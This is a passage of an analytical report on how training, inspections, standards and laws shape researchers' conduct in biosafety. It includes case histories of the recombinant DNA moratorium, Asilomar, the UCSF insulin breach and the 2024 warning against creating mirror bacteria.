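What chemists learn does not always lead them to consider misuse, even at Urbina's own company. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, had worked for years on predicting which chemicals are toxic, yet he told WRAL TechWire that the misuse of technology was "the last thing on my mind" as the head of a small drug company.

Chemistry has firmer norms than computing. A treaty bans chemical weapons, and in 2015 chemists from 24 countries drafted the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which ask the profession to guard against misuse and to teach others about it. The American Chemical Society expects the degree programmes it approves to cover safety and ethics. But a department can probably meet that expectation with lessons on protective equipment, honest data and authorship credit, so its graduates may know how to protect themselves from chemicals without ever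 having discussed how someone else could misuse them.

"Nothing of the sort" was also too strong a claim about computing. ABET, which accredits US computing degrees, requires graduates to be able to make informed judgements on legal and ethical grounds, and many universities teach whole courses on the ethics of technology. *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* (Fiesler, Garrett and Beard, 2020) examined 115 syllabuses and found that law, privacy and inequality were among the most common topics. A student could form strong views on facial recognition in such a course without learning that a model for designing medicines can also design poisons. So Urbina was right about the gap that worried him, but chemistry may have much the same gap.

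### Knowledge, judgement and conduct

Few studies have tested courses on misuse, but many have tested courses on research ethics, which cover subjects such as data, authorship and the treatment of people in experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 evaluations and found a modest overall effect. Watts and colleagues (2017) reviewed 66 studies and found a large effect on knowledge (0.78) and much smaller effects on moral reasoning (0.39) and moral judgement (0.25).

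These figures are differences in average scores, measured in standard deviations. An effect of 0.78 means the average person who took the course scored higher than about 78% of people who hadn't, compared with about 60% for an effect of 0.25.

*Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) used a stricter definition of research ethics, kept 30 studies and analysed each kind of learning separately.

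| What the course was meant to improve | Average effect | People per analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules and concepts | 0.64 | 1,086 |
| Judgement about ethical problems | 0.41 | 803 |
| Ability to notice ethical problems | 0.42 | 407 |
| Attitudes | 0.46 | 184 |
| Behaviour | 0.69 | 121 |

The behaviour figure is the largest and the least trustworthy. It comes from five results, and Katsarov and colleagues counted planned behaviour and people's confidence in their ability to act, as well as actual behaviour. A student who finishes a course sure that she would challenge her supervisor can therefore raise the score without ever doing so. The figure for judgement may also be a little high, since it falls to 0.33 after a correction for studies that seem to be missing from the literature.

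How teachers run a course seems to matter a lot. In a survey of 99 European research-integrity teachers, half the answers gave discussing cases as the best approach. But students' judgement barely improved when they only debated what was right (0.13). It improved much more when they had to work out how they would deal with a problem themselves, including the emotions and pressures involved (0.63). An advocate teaching virology students might therefore have them work out, and say aloud, what they would tell a supervisor who wanted to skip a safety review before a deadline.

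Courses that had students apply ethical guidelines improved their knowledge but not their judgement. Katsarov and colleagues suspect that people resist conclusions they haven't reached themselves, or think less hard when given the answer. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to change a field by teaching it a code of conduct.

People in compulsory courses also learned fewer facts than people in voluntary ones, perhaps because volunteers were keener. Good results from a voluntary course may therefore not carry over to the laboratories an advocate most wants to reach. The analysis found no such difference in judgement.

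There is less evidence on what researchers go on to do, and it is less encouraging. *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* found that researchers at institutions offering integrity training didn't report fewer questionable practices. The survey recorded only whether training was available, so some of these researchers may never have attended. Researchers did report fewer such practices where they thought their institution could detect and punish breaches, had people who knew how to handle them, and protected both whistleblowers and the accused. Honest institutions may be more likely to set up such systems, but the result at least suggests considering measures other than training.

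*Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey in Ethiopia, found no significant link between earlier ethics training and misconduct, and cites other studies on both sides. *A meta analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* pooled 25 programmes and found a minimal effect on perceptions, behaviour and awareness. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* reports that Michael Kalichman, who has long studied such teaching, answered "we don't know" when asked whether integrity education works in general.

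Still, a class can change what people do. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* describes two randomised trials by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, in which students who took a class on the ethics of eating meat then bought less meat at a campus restaurant. In the first trial, meat fell from 52% of their purchases to 45%, while a comparison group stayed at 52%. The researchers used receipts, so they didn't have to rely on the students' own accounts. But these students only had to change their lunch, whereas a virologist who gives up an experiment may lose a paper they need for their next job.

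### Safety training

Laboratory safety is easier to study than ethics, because an observer can see whether someone washes their hands. *Educational intervention on biosafety with hospital hygiene and cleaning workers* observed 106 hospital cleaners before and after a set of practical workshops. The cleaners washed their hands with soap and water before putting on protective clothing on 41.7% of the required occasions before the workshops and 75% afterwards.

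That is a big change, but there was no comparison group, and people may wash more carefully when they know someone is watching. The cleaners also had good reasons to comply, since handwashing takes only a minute and protects the person who does it. For the same reason, advocates can expect more from a course on accidents, which threaten laboratory staff directly, than from one on the misuse of published results.

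A study without observers may measure little except what people know they ought to say. In *Knowledge and self-reported practice of laboratory biosafety among medical laboratory professionals*, a survey in Mogadishu, 96.3% of staff said they followed standard operating procedures, but only 53.7% knew the colour code for infectious waste. Some of the staff who reported following the procedures presumably didn't know what they required.

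A randomised trial of ethics teaching doesn't necessarily show whether the teaching changes conduct. Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues (2013), in *Building research capacity in Botswana*, randomly assigned university staff and ethics reviewers to different kinds of online research-ethics teaching, but tested their reasoning and not their later conduct. No trial of biosecurity teaching seems to have checked whether scientists later designed experiments differently. An advocate who says that such teaching makes research safer is extrapolating from other subjects.

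### What inspections add

Inspections give people a reason to follow rules they already know. Qin, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Best practices for implementing biosafety inspections in a clinical laboratory*, asked 188 laboratory workers in Chengdu which of two hypothetical inspection systems would make them more willing to comply. Their answers could help in designing an inspection system, but researchers would have to study real inspections to learn whether they make anyone safer.

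California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries at random, which made it possible to test their effect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen. Injuries were 9.4% lower at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injury claims was 26% lower. The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the firms' survival. Costs fell by a larger percentage than injuries did, so the firms probably hadn't just stopped reporting minor injuries.

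Both groups had to obey the same safety laws and knew that an inspector might come, so the study measured only the added effect of an inspection. The laws and the fear of an inspection may already have prevented other injuries at all 818 workplaces.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that workplaces randomly chosen for inspection by the federal regulator had about 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. It estimated that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would do the most good. Choosing the workplaces likely to have the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. Inspections by a regulator with legal power can therefore improve even the riskiest workplaces.

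Biosafety inspectors couldn't easily copy this. Factories have enough injuries to predict where the next ones will happen, but pathogen escapes are rare and some laboratories hide their accidents. Inspectors would have to use a substitute measure, such as how often a laboratory misses a filter test.

### The surgical checklist

Surgeons have tested how far a standard depends on the people using it. The surgical team goes through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist aloud, confirming details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports that deaths fell by almost half when eight hospitals in eight countries tried it. Ontario's health ministry then required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety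 Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found almost no change in deaths at 101 Ontario hospitals.

| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Number studied before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | From 1.5% to 0.8% | From 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | From 11.0% to 7.0% | From 3.86% to 3.82% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the pilot study. It had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement during those months would have counted in the checklist's favour. The hospital staff also knew researchers were watching them. Some of the pilot hospitals were in poor countries and had more preventable deaths to begin with.

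The Ontario study also had weaknesses. It compared only three months before the checklist with three months after, and it relied on administrative records, which miss some complications. Its results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so it could have missed a useful benefit, although it was very unlikely to have missed one as large as the pilot's.

The other explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams didn't really use the checklist. Its hospitals reported using it in well over 90% of operations, but a nurse can tick all 19 boxes without the surgeon taking part. The pilot hospitals had local leaders who introduced the checklist and taught people to use it, while Ontario left training to each hospital. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and prominent patient safety researcher, thought this was the likely reason for the disappointing result. He argued in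 *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that hospitals need time and help to change how a team works.

A randomised trial in Norway supports him. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist itself is therefore unlikely to be useless. The most likely explanation is that the pilot's estimate of the benefit was too high and that many Ontario teams filled in the form without having the conversation.

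The effect of staff commitment is hard to separate from differences between hospitals that volunteer and those that don't. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that helped them introduce the checklist. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at those hospitals and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the 44 others. The programme may have caused the fall, but hospitals willing to finish a long safety programme may also have been improving in other ways.

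The same could happen with a biosafety form. Issues in Science and Technology's *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety* (2026) collects responses to a proposal for a national biosafety agency. One contributor, a former adviser to a US commission on biotechnology, distinguishes "caring for" safety concerns from "taking care of" them by ticking a box. Another, who studies high-containment laboratories, found their staff highly rigorous and very serious about protecting one another, so a form might work well with them, though they are the people who need it least.

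### How a standard changes incentives

A standard can also change the conduct of people who aren't committed to safety. It binds a laboratory's rivals too, and it makes breaches easier to see. A funder or journal editor can't easily check a technician's opinion that the ventilation is "a bit unreliable", but if the rule requires a test every six months, they can check whether the last one was a year ago.

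Finally, a standard can attach a cost to a breach. Suppose a safeguard costs a laboratory $30,000 a year, and the fine for skipping it is $200,000. If inspectors visit one laboratory in 20 each year, the expected fine is $10,000, so a head who cares only about money will skip the safeguard. If they visit one in five, the expected fine is $40,000 and he will pay for it. In general, a fine is enough for him only if

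chance of detection × fine > cost of the safeguard

With no inspections and no other way to detect a breach, even an enormous fine wouldn't change his decision.

Publicity can deter violations without more inspectors. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases that the US workplace safety regulator issued about serious violations. Nearby workplaces in the same industry then complied better, and one press release improved compliance as much as about 210 inspections would have. Laboratory heads care about their reputations too, but publicity could have the opposite effect in biology, where institutions already seem afraid to write things down. Laboratories could leave accidents out of their records, which is easier than hiding a missing guard rail from a factory inspector.

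Some standards depend less on people's motives because they make risky acts harder. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and his colleagues suggested checking people's credentials before giving them models, data or code that they could readily misuse. Companies could also limit how many molecules each user requests. Such controls would stop some people whom ethics training had not influenced. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, thought regulation might be premature until someone showed that the software made weapons easier to develop. In past programmes, things that looked possible in theory often failed in practice.

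### Codes, funding conditions and law

A standard can only change the incentives of the people it covers. Advocates mostly choose between voluntary codes, funding conditions and laws, and each leaves out a different group.

| Kind of standard | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses | Usual cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Scientists whose institutions or societies adopt it, in any country | Anyone who hasn't heard of it or doesn't care | Disapproval, if anybody notices |
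| Condition of funding | People and institutions that take the funder's money | Laboratories with other money | Loss of a grant or of future funding |
| Law | Everyone in the country who does the work it defines | Other countries, and work outside the definition | Fines, closure or prison |

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines offer advice on writing a voluntary code of conduct. Scientists at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University developed them with the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, and published them in 2021. The topics of their ten principles include training, research management and care in publishing results, and institutions can adapt them. Because no government has to enforce the guidelines, Chinese and American scientists could agree on them while their governments argued about much else. A code like this may be the only standard that the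 bird flu laboratory shares with its rival abroad.

The World Health Organization's 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences addresses a wider audience. It offers principles and practical tools to governments, funders, publishers, institutions and scientists, who can decide which to adopt. Countries without their own policy can borrow from it. But neither document provides for inspections, and a laboratory head who ignores both faces no consequences unless someone with power over him has adopted them.

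The Federation of American Scientists' *Dual Use Research* points out that the US biosecurity advisory board has no legal authority, but a scientist who rejected its advice could lose government funding. An advocate who helps write a voluntary code may therefore do the most good by persuading a funder to require it.

US policy on dangerous pathogens since 2012 has worked largely through funding. One respondent in Issues in Science and Technology complains that this approach has produced "limited oversight of much research and substantial oversight of limited research". Another, from the American Enterprise Institute, worries that oversight now changes with each administration. A laboratory head who expects the next president to drop a rule has less reason to rebuild a ventilation system to meet it.

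Laws can also cover private laboratories. US rules on select agents require anyone who holds a listed pathogen or toxin to register, regardless of who funds the work, and the FBI screens the people who have access. Because those rules depend on a list, they may not cover a dangerous organism that isn't on it. A separate US law makes it a crime to possess highly hazardous biological material without a peaceful, protective or research purpose. That law doesn't depend on a list of experiments, but it is aimed at people with bad intentions, and the head of the bird flu laboratory plainly has a research purpose, even if he is careless.

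Advocates can combine these standards so that each covers some of what the others miss. A shared code can reach rivals abroad, a funding condition can work quickly at home, and a law can cover local companies. But all of them work best on people who have an institution, a grant or at least a registered laboratory.

### The FBI and amateur biologists

Amateur biologists often have no employer to train them and no grant that a funder could withdraw. Some work in community laboratories, where members share equipment, and others work at home. Most do harmless things, such as making bacteria glow or testing whether a restaurant's fish is the species on the menu.

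The FBI's early dealings with amateur biologists went badly. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an artist in Buffalo who used biology in his work, called for help when his wife died, and the police found laboratory equipment and bacteria in his house. The FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. The bacteria were harmless, and prosecutors eventually charged him only with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge dismissed the case in 2008. Amateurs could reasonably conclude from the case that contact with the FBI was risky.

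From about 2009 the FBI tried a friendlier approach. Agents went to iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering, and visited community laboratories. In 2012 the bureau brought amateurs from several countries to a workshop in California. It wanted them to know their local agent and call if something seemed wrong. Edward You, who led much of this work and has since left the FBI, explains the reasoning in his response to the biosafety proposal. In his experience, the earliest warnings came from people, such as a graduate student who noticed an odd pattern or a facility manager who saw work that didn't match its stated purpose, and never from lists of pathogens or fixed rules. He wants education to create "a neighborhood watch for science".

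Some amateurs, especially in Europe, didn't want a police agency involved in their hobby and suspected that it was recruiting informants. *Is an FBI Agent a DIY Biologist Like Any Other?* (Tocchetti and Aguiton, 2015) examines how the outreach drew amateurs into the work of security. Other critics thought the attention made amateurs look more dangerous than they were, since few had the skill or equipment to make a pathogen more harmful. An agent can also never be only an adviser, because he may have to investigate an amateur who admits to a mistake.

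Voluntary uptake bias is a problem here too, because someone who wants to make a poison won't go to an FBI workshop. But You's approach requires only that people working nearby know whom to call. That could work well in a community laboratory, but it wouldn't help with someone working alone in a garage.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the outreach prevented anything, which would be very hard to do because serious attacks by amateurs are so rare. The outreach did show that an agency with the power to arrest people could also get many of them to talk to it. It didn't show how much they trusted the agency, and they might have told different things to an advocate who couldn't arrest them.

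### Somewhere to report

You's neighbourhood watch needs somewhere to send its warnings, and Stebbins thought biologists had nowhere to send them. A doctoral student in the bird flu laboratory, for example, might take a course that teaches her to recognise a dangerous change to an experiment, then see her supervisor propose one a month later. Her supervisor controls her thesis and her references, the university's biosafety officer works for the same institution, and calling the FBI would seem far too drastic. She may well say nothing, and feel worse about it than she would have without the course.

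The advice service that Stebbins proposed would give her another option. Its staff could explain what she might do and, if the matter was serious, approach the authorities on her behalf. In his article for the Federation of American Scientists, he admitted that the service couldn't promise complete anonymity, and that its managers might be legally required to report a crime. He was also certain that someone would abuse it to slow down a competitor or take revenge.

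Mistaken reports could be a bigger problem than malicious ones. In an invented example, 10,000 scientists take a course, and ten of them work beside someone doing something seriously dangerous. If five of those ten report it, and 1% of the other 9,990 raise a mistaken alarm, the service gets about 100 false reports and five real ones. Most of the people reported would therefore have done nothing wrong, and if the first response was a police visit or a newspaper story, scientists would soon stop reporting anything.

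Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which studies them but can't punish anybody. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise pilots for accidental violations they report promptly. Biologists could have a similar system for accidents, although it would suit reports of a broken filter better than reports of a colleague's suspicious behaviour, which somebody has to investigate.

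An advocate who offers training to a laboratory should find out beforehand where its staff can report concerns. If they can report them only within the laboratory, she could ask the university or a professional society to appoint someone outside it before the first class, and tell the laboratory head that this person will also protect him from false accusations.

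## Recombinant DNA and mirror life, where researchers led the restraint

Twice since 1970, biologists have asked their own field to hold back before anything had gone wrong. In 1974 they paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 2024 a group that included people hoping to build a "mirror" bacterium said that nobody should build one. Advocates who would rather talk to researchers than campaign against them will find both cases encouraging. They should still ask who raised the alarm, what those people stood to lose, whom they left out, and whether the most reluctant researchers followed the resulting rule.

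### A phone call to Paul Berg

In 1970 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, proposed that his graduate student Janet Mertz splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus linked to tumours, into a virus that infects bacteria. She discussed the plan at a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory course in June 1971. Robert Pollack, an instructor, then rang Berg to talk him out of it, as Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* Pollack feared that tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe.

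Pollack had no power over Berg, so this was engagement without outside pressure. But Pollack was a fellow scientist, and the danger he described was partly to Berg himself. An advocate worried about the misuse of published results would have neither advantage.

Berg's decision also did not bind anyone else. In 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford showed how to copy foreign genes in bacteria using plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry the genes in. Other laboratories soon asked for plasmids, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of them planned the same type of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. His caution had left the decision to less cautious people, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

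Scientists at a 1973 conference had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem, and Berg chaired the resulting committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked scientists to think carefully before splicing in ordinary animal DNA, but not to pause that work.

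The letter's eleven signatories admitted that the risks that worried them were potential, not demonstrated, and that they might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. Boyer and Cohen signed even though their lead in the new technique gave them a lot to lose. But the pause applied equally to their rivals, and it ended after about seven months.

Many scientists protested against the recombinant DNA moratorium, but nobody is known to have broken it. Irving Johnson of Eli Lilly recalled that the drug company also stopped work. Few laboratories had the materials at that stage, and academics who cheated could hardly have published their results without revealing that they had broken the moratorium.

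### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether and how to resume the paused recombinant DNA experiments. The organisers let in a few lawyers and 16 reporters, who agreed to file nothing until the meeting was over. Alexander Capron recalled to Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers warned the researchers to take the lead in being careful, or "there would be others who would step in" who would know less and care less about the scientists' enthusiasm. So even at the most famous example of scientific self-restraint, the participants faced the threat of outside intervention.

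Most participants agreed that research should resume under strict precautions. NIH's advisory committee adopted the draft conclusions as interim rules on the day the conference ended, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required stricter precautions for experiments that seemed more dangerous, ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, scientists also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

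The guidelines bound researchers who took NIH money, which at the time meant most of those doing such work. Private companies didn't have to follow them, but Cook-Deegan says they did. Over several years, members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, and none passed. The reasons Cook-Deegan gives include growing agreement that the risk was low, the first successes in copying useful genes, and spirited lobbying by scientists, whose field had restrained itself in 1974 but opposed the bills.

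Critics complain that the scientists at Asilomar defined the problem narrowly, as a matter of laboratory safety, so that only scientists would seem qualified to solve it. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer objected in 1975 that the conference had given no explicit thought to wider social and ethical implications, such as the eventual genetic engineering of humans (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the model of scientists governing themselves, rather than the rules, as Asilomar's real legacy.

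The lawyers' warning gives this complaint some support, since it encouraged the scientists to act partly to stay in charge. But a narrow question also had advantages. Researchers could test whether weakened bacteria survived outside a laboratory, and NIH could relax the rules when the results were reassuring. Cook-Deegan contrasts this with research on human fetuses, where people disagreed about morals and Congress fought over the same bans for decades.

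Johnson pointed out that most of the scientists invited were molecular biologists, and wrote that experts in infectious disease and containment relaxed the restrictions when they reconsidered them. The invited scientists seem to have made the rules stricter than necessary because they lacked the relevant expertise, whereas critics of self-regulation usually expect insiders to write lax rules.

#### The fight in Cambridge

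The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had no say at Asilomar. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for some of the riskier experiments, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci led the opposition. The city council imposed its own moratorium and appointed a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to hear both sides. The panel recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards, and the council lifted its moratorium early in 1977.

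The city's new rules also covered private laboratories, which the federal guidelines did not. Several other local governments passed ordinances too. The panel's moderate answer should reassure scientists who fear that outsiders will always ban what they don't understand. Vellucci was not satisfied. In March 1977 he went to Washington to complain that the National Academy of Sciences hadn't invited him to its symposium on the subject, and to ask who would control the research.

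### The race to clone insulin

That same month, researchers at UCSF were dealing with a breach of the guidelines that almost nobody outside the university knew about. They were trying to copy the rat gene for insulin in bacteria, a step towards making human insulin for people with diabetes. Their rivals included teams at Harvard and City of Hope, a medical centre near Los Angeles. The National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) warns that calling this a race hides how much the groups' goals differed, but the teams did feel rushed. They sometimes worked around the clock, while the NIH committee that approved new plasmids met four times a year.

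The UCSF team wanted to use a plasmid called pBR322, which was easier to work with than the older ones and, its designers thought, safer. NIH's committee provisionally approved it in January 1977, but the rules also required the NIH director to certify it.

| Date in 1977 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, hears by phone that NIH has approved pBR322 and starts work |
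| February 4 | He and his colleagues learn that NIH hasn't certified it |
| March 3 | They are still studying the bacteria they have already made |
| March 9–15 | Howard Goodman, who runs the laboratory, talks to Eli Lilly and the new biotechnology company Genentech |
| March 19 | Ullrich destroys the bacteria |
| April 18 | NIH certifies a different plasmid, which the team uses to repeat the work |
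| May 23 | Goodman and William Rutter, the head of department, announce the result without mentioning the breach |
| July 7 | NIH certifies pBR322 |
| September 30 | *Science* reports the breach |

The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported the researchers' claim that they had destroyed the bacteria as soon as they realised their mistake, but more than six weeks had passed since the February meeting.

The evidence about those weeks comes mostly from a patent case between the University of California and Eli Lilly. Cook-Deegan reprints part of the trial judge's 1995 decision. The judge found that the first use of pBR322 was not necessarily an intentional violation, but that the researchers knowingly broke the guidelines after February 4. He also found that they kept using the results for commercial reasons and published data from the uncertified plasmid as if it came from the certified one. Goodman's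 notes of a call to Genentech on March 15 read "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." Rutter and Goodman testified that they had destroyed all the copied DNA, but the judge didn't believe them.

An appeal court later reversed part of the decision. Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, held that breaking NIH's guidelines would not have mattered to a patent examiner, so it couldn't make the patent unenforceable. The court did not find that the researchers had followed the guidelines.

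The breach fits the incentive problem. It began as a misunderstanding and continued after the team had a valuable result. Neither Rutter nor Goodman formally reported it. The chairman of the university's safety committee heard rumours through a laboratory technician, and the NIH office in charge apparently learned of it from the reporter at *Science*. The official investigations ended with no further action. A researcher comparing the value of the insulin gene with the likely penalty would have seen little reason to stop.

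But the guidelines had some effect. The team destroyed bacteria containing the first mammalian gene that anyone had copied in this way, then repeated the work with an inferior plasmid while rivals were close behind. Because pBR322 was safer than the alternative, the breach doesn't show that the researchers would have ignored a serious danger, but they were willing to judge for themselves when a rule didn't matter. That would be more alarming in a laboratory working on bird flu.

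Two other cases suggest that the threat of losing grants could make some reluctant scientists follow the rules, but not all. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School helped to write the guidelines but thought the dangers were "imaginary". When NIH couldn't find one of his forms, it suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months, though investigators concluded that his laboratory had always complied with the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients, in Israel and Italy, without his university's approval. He had told both patients that he wouldn't use it. After rumours spread among other scientists and a newspaper published the story, he lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

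Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed a stricter law if the UCSF breach had become public in the spring of 1977. The voluntary system may therefore have survived partly because its first failure stayed secret for six months. He also thinks a strict law would have been a serious mistake, because the research turned out to be so safe and useful.

### The 2025 anniversary

In February 2025, about 75 people formed a circle on the beach at Asilomar and threw sand into a pit. This was a "burial ceremony" for the 1975 conference, held at the start of a 50th anniversary meeting, according to an account published by the Center for Genetics and Society. More than 300 people took part in the meeting. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* says the organisers deliberately invited a wider range of people, including policymakers, social scientists, artists and students. Some participants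 came from Africa, which had no one at the original conference, according to ISAAA AfriCenter.

The organisers had evidently accepted some of the criticism about who was missing in 1975, but the bigger meeting didn't necessarily have more power. Its participants produced 27 "entreaties" about how to govern biotechnology, which nobody has to act on.

They did broadly agree that scientists should draw red lines around biological weapons and mirror life. The campaign group Biosafety Now, which wanted more attention to gain-of-function research, called mirror life "an easy target".

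### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth mostly uses only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists, but chemists have made individual mirror molecules for decades, and some are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

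That durability would be a problem in something that could reproduce. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that enzymes and important parts of the immune system recognise molecules by their shape, and often can't act on the reversed form. People can taste mirror-image glucose, for instance, but can't get energy from it. The immune system might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either.

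A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, so it might starve. British scientific advisers have also pointed out, according to KZ24 News, that its reversed structure could make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Researchers can't test either possibility on a mirror bacterium without making one, which is what the critics want to prevent.

### How the builders changed their minds

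In 2019, scientists at a US National Science Foundation meeting were excited about mirror biology, and government funders in China and Germany backed major projects in the field. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told The New York Times (2024) that making a mirror cell would create "a second tree of life". She also hoped such cells might produce new medicines.

The alarm about mirror cells came from Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist whose work included looking for such risks. He had vaguely wondered whether the cells might be dangerous, and took the idea more seriously as making them became more feasible. He raised it with biosecurity experts at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on threats such as pandemics. Over 2023 and 2024, informal conversations among biosecurity experts, immunologists, ecologists and the people trying to build mirror cells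 grew into a working group of 38 scientists.

These conversations worked because each group knew something the others didn't. Adamala had assumed that the immune system would somehow detect any invader, and was surprised to learn that it might not. The immunologists and ecologists could have told her earlier, but they had thought of mirror cells as science fiction.

In December 2024 the group published its warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. The group concluded that "mirror bacteria and other mirror organisms should not be created", as *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports. The authors included Craig Venter, a pioneer of synthetic cells, and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak. MIT Technology Review's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* says that many of those involved in the 2019 meeting had reversed course by then.

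Several authors gave up a long-term scientific goal, and Adamala dropped her own plans for a mirror cell. That was a real sacrifice after years of thought, but they could still work on mirror molecules and ordinary synthetic cells, and a mirror organism was at least a decade away. Most of them also seem to have been unaware of the danger rather than unwilling to act on it. Mirror life is therefore good evidence that advocates should explain risks to researchers, but only weak evidence about researchers who already understand a risk and carry on.

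### What the warning has produced

The working group planned further meetings to test its conclusions, and scientists and regulators met at the National University of Singapore in September 2026. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers also warned that year that mirror cells might evade natural barriers, with potentially catastrophic results. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. The Straits Times article calls for global rules and for companies to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA.

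So far these are mostly warnings and proposals. The US funding ban of July 2026 might cover work on a mirror bacterium, since it applies to work that could weaken immunity to an agent or help the agent evade detection. But it doesn't apply to privately funded research or foreign laboratories.

John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. Part of the difficulty is deciding where research should stop. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes large mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on the molecules themselves, though he was not defending the creation of mirror bacteria. But some of those molecules could also help someone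 build a mirror cell, so a rule that protects all of his work may leave less work for anyone who wants to build one.

Some laboratories have also said they aim to build a mirror cell, according to *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a report by the research organisation RAND. RAND expects that some scientists may go ahead because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the organism, and that others might want a weapon. It recommends that the United States begin with China and other scientific powers, because an agreement only among allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. This recommendation applies the argument for engaging with the riskiest actors to governments.

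Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, so nobody knows whether the researchers least willing to accept restraint will comply. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to build one in 10 to 30 years.

### Why these may be easy cases

Restraint is easier to maintain when few groups could break it, as the unilateralist's curse implies. If each group able to build a mirror bacterium had a 1% chance of doing so despite the warnings, the chance that at least one did would be about 3% with three groups and 39% with 50. Recombinant DNA techniques spread quickly, and the informal trust of 1974 was already strained by 1977.

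Little money was at stake when the researchers made their commitments. In 1975 recombinant DNA had no practical application, and scientists agreed to the pause before anyone knew who would benefit most from breaking it. Two years later Goodman had a gene that companies wanted. Mirror bacteria, like recombinant DNA in 1975, have no practical application yet, and drug companies can work on mirror molecules without them.

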